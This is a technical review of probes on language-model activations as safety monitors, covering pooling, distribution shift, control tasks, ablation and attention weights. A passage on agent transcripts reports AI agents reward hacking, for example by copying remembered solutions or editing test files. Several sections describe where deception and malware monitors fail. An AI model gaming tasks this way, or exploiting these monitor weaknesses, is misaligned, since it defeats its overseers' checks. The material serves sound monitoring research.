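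A probe and a prompted language model should be compared at the same false positive rate. The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as prompted models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes' weakness at low false positive rates showed up only in the separate comparison with Llama-3.3-70B. Combining a probe with a language model often worked better than using either alone, but adding the prompted 1-billion-parameter Gemma gave much worse results than the probe alone.

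Two further controls are easy to run. The first is to train the probe on shuffled labels, which should give an AUROC near 0.5. A much higher value suggests a leak between the training and test sets. The second is to remove text that states the answer. Sarfati and colleagues found that GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its forecast in its reasoning, where the probe could read it. On the full test set, the probe's AUROC was 0.10 higher than that of the model's stated confidence. On the 423 of 2,960 answers that had no draft and a usable confidence, the difference was 0.055, and its interval included zero.

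### Scattered and concentrated evidence

Studies that compare pooling rules disagree about which is best, partly because they use labels whose evidence sits in different places. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio compared three rules on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the AUROCs of their logistic-regression and attention probes on datasets that differed from the training data:

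| Behaviour | Last token | Mean | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.571 | 0.722 | 0.685 |
| High-stakes conversations | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

Averaging did well on high-stakes conversations, as it had for McKenzie and colleagues. The sycophancy replies, by contrast, follow a template such as "I think 18 − 12 = 5", and the sycophantic and honest versions differ only near the end. In one example, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's mistake. The replies shown in the paper are only 11 to 14 tokens long, so dilution from averaging can matter even in a single sentence.

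The differences between mean and attention pooling are small, and the two methods' 95% intervals overlap in every row. The researchers used a mean-pooled probe to choose the layer, which may have slightly favoured mean pooling.

Sarfati and colleagues' comparison is more relevant here because their test prompts were longer, averaging about 2,900 tokens, with most of the tokens coming from news articles. They compared how well mean, attention and covariance probes at all 36 layers of Eternis-Forecaster 8B predicted which forecasts would prove correct.

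A covariance probe calculates two short lists of weighted sums for each token, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages the products over the text. This lets it detect features that tend to occur in the same tokens. It still gives every token equal weight, so dilution should affect it much as it affects a mean probe.

Attention probes ranked the forecasts well but gave probabilities that were too extreme. Covariance probes ranked them about as well and gave more accurate probabilities. The researchers measured this accuracy with the expected calibration error. They grouped forecasts by predicted probability, then averaged the gap between each group's probability and the share of its forecasts that proved correct. The covariance probe they chose had an error of 0.044, about half the error of the model's own stated confidence.

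The order of the probes differed between models. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.768 for the mean probe preferred for practical use. On GLM-4.5-Air, the selected probe was an attention probe with an AUROC of 0.783 and a calibration error of 0.102, close to the lowest of any probe (0.097). The gaps are so small that no probe seems best in general for scattered evidence at this length. Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct by rescaling the probabilities using validation data, which leaves the ranking of texts unchanged.

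### Few examples and rare positives

The clearest failure of attention pooling is in Bakker and Louizos (2026), *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They wanted probes that would still work when the language model changed. Each activation vector combined the residual stream from every layer. Two models' activations aren't directly comparable, so they replaced each vector with a list of its angles to the activations of 600 reference examples, called anchors.

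The task was to detect unsafe answers. Six models answered prompts from two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled the answers. Each dataset had only 600 training prompts, and unsafe answers were much rarer than safe ones. A linear probe on the averaged angles reached an AUROC of 0.946 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat. A one-head attention probe on the same angles was consistently much worse on both datasets.

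Bakker and Louizos suspected that the attention probe lagged behind the mean probe because positives were rare. If 5% of 600 answers are unsafe, an attention probe has only 30 positive examples from which to learn where to attend. Giving the rarer class more weight in training helped the attention probe substantially and gave the mean probe no overall benefit, but this only narrowed the gap. Stronger weight decay brought a further small gain, which suggests that overfitting was part of the problem.

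On BeaverTails, the attention probe did nearly as well as the mean probe on short answers but much worse on long ones. One possible reason is that longer answers contain more tokens on which a poorly trained query can wrongly put its weight. The Toxic-chat results don't fit this explanation neatly, because the gap after balancing was largest on medium-length answers.

The researchers also trained attention probes on ordinary activations, which did about as well as mean probes, even at low false positive rates. So neither the small dataset nor the rare positives can fully explain the failure. The failure seems to require both attention pooling and angles to anchors, and the researchers say they don't know why. The result is better evidence that small training sets are risky than that attention probes are flawed.

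Rare positives also make testing harder. When Bakker and Louizos added OLMo-3-7B, only about 1% of its BeaverTails answers were unsafe, or around two in a test set of 200. One of the three test sets had none, so its AUROC was undefined. The matched pairs in the malware design avoid this problem, but their false alarm counts still need rescaling to the rate of attacks expected in real use.

### Test texts that differ from the training texts

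Distribution shift often lowers accuracy more than a poor choice of pooling does. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The attention probe's AUROC was 0.989 on a test set where honest and deceptive examples again differed only in their instructions, but 0.657 on one where the answers themselves contained the lies. The mean probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.706. Bakker and Louizos tested ordinary mean-pooled probes on Toxic-chat and found an AUROC of 0.727 for those trained on BeaverTails, compared with 0.886 for those trained on Toxic-chat.

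The losses are far larger at a low false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the high-stakes attention probe caught 94% of the positive texts that resembled its training data but only 7% of those in real conversations, where its AUROC was still 0.755. The sycophancy attention probe fell from 87% to 5%, although its AUROC of 0.861 seems good. Reporting only AUROC in a long-text test could easily hide a failure this large.

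McKenzie and colleagues got a much better result on the same set of conversations, an AUROC of about 0.96 with a 70-billion-parameter model. Model size, which Bajwa and Poesio suggest as the explanation, can account for only a small part of the gap, because McKenzie and colleagues' own probes averaged 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on the 70-billion-parameter one. The choice of layer and the amount of training data also differed, and either could matter more than model size.

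Length is another kind of distribution shift, and it was the one that caused Kramár and colleagues' attention probe, trained on short texts, to fail. Comparing pooling rules on short, familiar texts is therefore little help in choosing one for long, unfamiliar texts.

### Agent transcripts

Transcripts of AI agents' work can run to millions of tokens and mix code, tool output and reasoning. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes monitors for these transcripts. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three agent benchmarks.

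The researchers first looked for a direction in the models' activations that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. They used neither a head-output probe nor an attention probe to find it. One ordinary web text that strongly activated this direction was about computers designed to do well on speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes for the signal detected hacks that language models reading the agents' reasoning had missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data.

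Such high hacking rates make false alarms hard to measure. If 96% of 1,000 runs contain a hack, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time. Only 40 honest runs are left to estimate the false positive rate, and even if the monitor flagged none of them, its true rate could still be about 7%. Monitoring at scale requires a much more precise estimate. Goodfire mentions an investigation at Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts, where even a 0.1% rate could produce more than 400,000 false alarms if most of the transcripts were honest.

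Length is a confounder here too, since an agent that copies an answer may finish sooner than one that solves the problem. Some hacks also leave evidence that a simple program can check, such as an edited test file. A post on the forum LessWrong is titled *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*. A monitor for agents should therefore beat such checks as well as the five baselines above.

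### Symptoms, likely causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The probe catches a request alone but misses it at the start of a long text | Dilution | Compare the scores of the harmful and harmless requests as length grows |
| An attention probe misses requests only when they come at the end | The preceding text changed the request's vectors | Score the request's own tokens with and without that text |
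| A head-output probe misses requests when the user asks about something else | The head doesn't attend to the request | Measure the head's attention to it, then append a relevant question |
| False alarms rise with length | A maximum over more tokens, or unfamiliar material | Find the token or window that set the score |
| AUROC is high at each length but lower overall | Scores shift with length | Plot harmless scores by length and set thresholds on validation texts |
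| AUROC is high but the probe catches little at 1% false positives | A few harmless texts score very high, often after a distribution shift | Read the highest-scoring harmless texts |
| A length-only predictor does as well as the probe | The classes differ in length | Match lengths and test again |
| A word classifier does as well as the probe | Giveaway vocabulary | Test on texts with misleading words |
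| An attention probe does worse than a mean probe | Scattered evidence, rare positives or overfitting | Add positives, rebalance the classes and try stronger weight decay |
| Test results are excellent but results in use are poor | Versions of one source in several sets, or a distribution shift | Divide the data again by source and test on recent real texts |

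## What a probe's accuracy and attention weights show about the model

A probe that does well on new long texts is good enough for a monitor. People often also conclude from such a probe that the model knows a request is malicious, or that a particular head detects malware. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence beyond accurate prediction.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
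|---|---|---|
| The activations predict the label | Few errors on new texts | Wording, topic or length may give the label away |
| The model represents the concept | The probe works when wording and concept point different ways, and the same kind of probe fails on arbitrary labels | A related concept could produce the same results |
| This head carries the concept | A probe on this head beats probes on other heads, and copying the head's output into another text carries the concept with it | Other heads may carry the same content, and copying may move much more than the concept |
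| The model uses the concept | Removing it changes the model's behaviour more than random changes of the same size do | The damage may be general, or other parts of the model may hide it |

A probe can predict a label accurately even if the model never computed it. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain knowledge that the input lacks. A sufficiently powerful probe could work out the label from the input embeddings alone. A linear probe on one head can compute very little, so its success is better evidence that the model computed the label. But its failure doesn't show that the information is missing, because a nonlinear probe may still find it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several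 languages.

Even a perfectly accurate probe may not show that the model represents the concept of interest. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes on the model Chameleon-7B to tell spatial navigation problems from logical expressions, and they reached ceiling accuracy in every layer. The paper attributes this to vocabulary, since one task uses words like "left" and "forward" and the other uses "True" and "and". The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model represents space.

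### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe can do well just by learning which word is which. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. For a probe that tells nouns from verbs, it might look like this:

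| Word | Real label | Control label (coin toss) |
|---|---|---|
| server | noun | A |
| delete | verb | A |
| logs | noun | B |
| encrypt | verb | B |

The researcher trains one probe on the real labels and another of the same design on the control labels, then tests both on new sentences that contain the same words. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity. Suppose one design scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the control labels, while a smaller one scores 94% and 61%. The smaller design is less accurate, but its selectivity is 33 points instead of 5, so it gives better evidence that the model represents the difference between nouns and verbs. The larger design could have memorised labels on the real task, though it may not have.

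Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a different and easier test. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) trained probes on seven models to tell whether a sentence has a short or a long time horizon. The best probe for each model and type of sentence was between 98.8% and 99.5% accurate. With shuffled labels, average accuracy was between 49.4% and 50.5%, so they conclude that the probe's capacity explains none of its success.

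That conclusion is too strong for half of the data, where the horizon came from one of 13 phrases, such as "this afternoon" or "in a decade". Shuffling gives the same phrase both labels, so even a probe that memorised the phrases would fall to chance accuracy. A control task with one fixed random label per phrase would test whether the probe can memorise them, and it very probably can. The other half of the data is better evidence because it has no time words. The probe has to use the activity, such as drawing up an estate plan, and its accuracy was just as high.

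For the malware probe, a control task could give each subject, such as ransomware, phishing or keyloggers, a random label and test on new requests about the same subjects. The control should repeat every step of training, including the search through all the heads for a head-output probe and the training of a new query for an attention probe.

### Information that a model encodes but may not use

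*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) looked for such information in models small enough that the researchers knew what the task required. They trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer to continue sequences such as "([{}])". To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open.

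Each sequence also has a depth at every position, meaning the number of brackets still open (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example), and a distance between any two brackets in the tree formed by their nesting. The researchers trained probes to read depth and distance from the residual stream, then removed the directions that the probes had found. They also blocked the second layer's attention to the matching opening bracket. They measured accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart:

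| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Random intervention of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Remove two distance directions | 0.0 points | −19.7 points |
| Remove eight distance directions | −1.5 points | −48.5 points |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −96.7 points | −1.4 points |

Removing the depth directions did not lower performance on the harder versions of the task. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models depend far more on attention to the matching bracket than on the directions the probes read.

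The result for attention is convincing, but the evidence that the model doesn't use depth and distance is weaker. The distance probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the true values (0.35). The depth probe did much better, explaining 71% to 89% of the variance in the harder versions. But both probes read the final layer, after the model has already found the bracket. If the researchers also removed the depth and distance directions there, as their description suggests, there was no later attention step that could have used them.

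An appendix supports this objection. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the head's queries and keys instead, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from almost 1. The model apparently does use these directions in computing attention, although the appendix doesn't compare this result with the effect of removing random directions. A removal test only shows whether the model needs the information where the researcher removes it.

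Larger models show a less extreme version of this separation between what a model encodes and what it uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among the most important for the model's answers. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The probe therefore read some information the model used and some it mostly didn't, and its weights alone couldn't distinguish the two.

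### Removing a head

Ablation is the usual test of whether a model uses a head, but it is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, on prompts that repeat a list of four words and stop before the last one.

The most basic ablation error is removing the wrong numbers. GPT-2's attention code returns 768 numbers after the output matrix has mixed the heads, so setting the first 64 to zero removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of the first head's. The same mistake would invalidate a head-output probe, because the probe would read a mixture of all the heads. Huang found this mistake in existing ablation code. Its measured effects had almost no correlation with those of correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods' five most important heads did not overlap.

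Accuracy can also be too coarse to show the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 completed 99.5% of the lists correctly, so its confidence could fall considerably without changing many answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right word, using half the lists to choose the top five heads and the other half to test them. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the word's probability by about two thirds. Removing a random head lowered the log-probability by 0.029 on average.

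These heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter for much else too, since removing them also hurt GPT-2 on arithmetic. The extra harm to copying was suggestive in the first run, but in a larger run, removing random sets of heads caused at least as much extra harm 27% of the time. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because backup heads sometimes take over when it is removed.

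High probe accuracy is a poor guide to which heads affect the model's behaviour. Gupta and Shenk report almost no overlap between the heads that most strongly represent the time horizon and those that control the model's behaviour. Steering through selected heads, as Li and colleagues did, shows that those heads can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on what the probe reads there.

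### Copying a head's output into another prompt

A head might pass both a probing test and an ablation test without holding the specific concept a researcher attributes to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, added a harder test. If a head carries the instruction "add", then copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

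Quirke used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of question, about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. The clearest case was Qwen2.5-7B on clock times:

1. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting its probability to about 15% of what it had been. The largest drop on any other kind of question was 0.486.
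2. Simple classifiers could read the kind of question from the selected heads, with accuracies of 77% to 91% across Qwen's question types.
3. Putting back the leading head's original output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Putting it back at the answer's tokens repaired 6%.
4. Copying that head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209. But copying from another subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.338.

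Copying this head's output moved the model towards the other prompt's answer, but it did so at least as much when both prompts asked for the same operation. The output therefore seems to have carried general context from the prompt, not addition. Without the same-operation control, the 1.209 could easily have been mistaken for a successful transfer. The other heads and sets of heads that passed the repair test at the prompt's tokens also failed to transfer cleanly.

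A null result is informative only if the method can detect a transferable state when one exists, so Quirke ran two positive controls. One added a known task direction, averaged from worked examples, to prompts that didn't specify the task, and Qwen's success rate rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else.

The other control used small models trained to add and subtract. One of three training runs produced a compact state for the operation. Changing this state made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random change. The other two runs produced no strong state of this kind, so they provided no test of the method.

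Both controls changed the residual stream, and neither reproduced the difficult case, in which a head's output competes with an explicit instruction in a large model. The failed transfers are therefore good evidence against calling these heads "addition heads", but weak evidence that no transferable state exists anywhere. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. A monitor doesn't need this kind of transfer, since a probe can work well by reading general context, but such a probe may fail when the same kind of request appears in a different setting.

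### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights can be displayed as highlighting over a text, but researchers argued in 2019 about whether the brightest words are the reason for the result. The networks in that debate processed a text with a recurrent encoder, then used one trained attention layer to combine the tokens for a classifier.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed without it, and generally found weak correlations. They also shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones, while keeping the rest of the network fixed, and often got almost the same prediction. If two very different sets of weights produce the same prediction, neither can be the only explanation. For example, if three tokens have values of 2, 2 and −1, the weights (0.8,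 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give a weighted sum of 1.7.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them for one text at a time shows little about what a trained network would do. They trained whole networks to match the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler classifier that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped this classifier more than equal weights did, while the deliberately different ones were much less useful. On some datasets, however, the original network worked about as well with equal weights as with learned ones, so attention explained little there.

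The two sets of results are compatible. Learned weights contain information about which words matter, but other weights could have produced the same prediction.

An attention probe closely resembles the networks in this dispute, except that its encoder is a frozen language model. Its attention weights show which tokens the probe learned to weight heavily when trained on a particular dataset, and another probe on the same model could weight different ones. The entropy of these weights, which EleutherAI measured, is also a property of the probe rather than the model. The weights of one of the model's own attention heads do describe how the model reads the text, but only that head's part in it.

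In both cases, a highlighted token may already contain information from earlier text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The word itself was irrelevant, but an earlier head had attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" to 0.08.

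In a million-token text, a probe could highlight a line break that holds information from a request thousands of tokens earlier. One can check this by changing the request but not the line break, and seeing whether the line break's contribution to the score changes.

### Dividing a prediction among heads and tokens

Attention weights don't reflect the values, but these are easy to include when the probe is linear. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, included them for head-output probes that classify the relation between two entities, such as a bridge and the river it crosses. They had the model fill in the blanks in a sentence, and they read the activations just before it wrote the second entity.

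Their probes read each head's contribution after the output matrix, W_O z_h. In each trial, they picked 5 or 10 relations and trained a probe on one or five examples of each. To keep the probe small, they ranked every number in the activations by how well it separated a relation's examples from the others, and kept the best 3,000 per relation. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Input to the probe | 5 relations, 5 examples each | 10 relations, 5 examples each | 5 relations, 1 example each | 10 relations, 1 example each |
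|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, heads kept separate | 91.1% | 84.7% | 42.8% | 30.8% |
| Attention, heads not separated | 86.8% | 73.0% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP, heads kept separate | 90.0% | 85.8% | 40.1% | 30.7% |
| MLP, heads not separated | 85.9% | 78.4% | 38.4% | 32.9% |
| Attention to the first entity only, heads kept separate | 64.6% | 53.9% | 28.8% | 19.5% |

Popovič and Färber describe separate attention contributions as consistently the strongest input, and these contributions ranked first in all four models in tests with five relations and five examples. This is probably because a probe on separate heads can give weight to the one head that attends to the word "crosses" and ignore the rest, whereas adding the heads together mixes their signals. Using only what the heads took from the last token of the first entity's name lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, so most of the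 evidence lies outside that name.

The advantage disappeared in the other settings. With ten relations and five examples, the separate MLP contributions were slightly better in every model. With one example per relation, separating the attention heads was much worse than not separating them.

The selection step probably explains much of this. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads that each produce 4,096 numbers, about 4.2 million in total. With five relations and one example of each, an uninformative number has a one-in-five chance of ranking the right example first, so about 840,000 would do so by chance. With five examples of each, the chance of ranking all five right examples above the other 20 is 1 in 53,130, so only about 79 would. Using heads separately therefore requires enough labelled examples to distinguish useful heads from those that score well by chance.

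To explain a prediction, the researchers take the probe's weights for the predicted relation and subtract a weighted average of its weights for the others. Call the result Δw. A head's HeadScore is the dot product of Δw with that head's contribution. Because the contribution is itself a sum over tokens, the same calculation also gives each token a share:

HeadScore of h = Δw_h · W_O z_h

TokenScore of j = Σ_h Δw_h · (α_hj W_O v_hj)

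For a yes/no probe that predicts "yes", Δw is simply the probe's weight vector. Take the head from the "delete the logs" example, with attention weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245 and a probe that reads z_h with weights (1, −1). The dot products of the probe's weights with the three values are 3, −1 and −1. Now add a second head with attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and dot products of 1, 0 and 2. Multiplying each dot product by its attention weight gives:

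| | delete | the | logs | HeadScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 1.995 | −0.090 | −0.245 | 1.660 |
| Second head | 0.100 | 0.000 | 1.600 | 1.700 |
| TokenScore | 2.095 | −0.090 | 1.355 | 3.360 |

An attention probe allows the same exact division. With a bias of −0.5, the final score is 2.86. The first head gives "logs" almost a quarter of its attention, but the word lowers that head's score. Highlighting words by attention weight would hide this effect.

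In a harder test with 16 relations, Popovič and Färber used TokenScore to check whether their probes relied on giveaway words. The scores had a correlation of only about 0.1 with how characteristic each word was of the predicted relation. Only 5% to 8% of the errors closely followed such words, and the researchers conclude that the probes don't rely mainly on vocabulary. But almost half of the positive evidence came from characteristic words, and counting errors can't show how often vocabulary led to correct answers. A word such as "crosses" is also both a giveaway and the actual evidence, so this question may have no clear answer.

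Accuracy in the harder test varied widely between relations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed examples and false alarms, was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to and 40% for "part of". Probes were more precise when their evidence came from fewer heads. HeadScore could therefore serve as a rough warning that a probe is unreliable when labels are scarce, although this is only a correlation across 16 relations.

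The sentences in this study were short, but the method would suit the hidden malware requests. Comparing the sum of the TokenScores in the request with the sum in the surrounding code would show which of the two led the probe to flag the text, as long as earlier layers hadn't already moved information between them. Popovič and Färber point out that TokenScore explains the probe's decision, not the model's.

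### Heads that behave differently on other texts

An attention head can seem to do only one job because researchers have tested it on only one kind of text. Luger and colleagues' tool HeadVis shows what a head attends to across a broad sample of data. Researchers already knew that one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. In the broader data, it also linked the two tokens of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Among years, it attended strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986.

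A probe trained on that head's output to detect wide lines might react to dates if its training set contained no dates. But a head's output has many dimensions, so the three behaviours can occupy different directions, and a probe trained on examples of all three could learn to separate them.

Another head was known for choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to have the more general role of finding content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

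A third head shows the opposite problem, where a clear result on artificial sentences doesn't carry over to ordinary text. Each of 185 artificial sentences described five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text, and some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places.

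The same check is worth running on any head chosen for a probe. Before using a "malware head", one could collect the ordinary texts it scores highest and see what they have in common. The heads that matter most for long inputs may be the hardest to check this way, because there has been less research on heads that attend over long distances.
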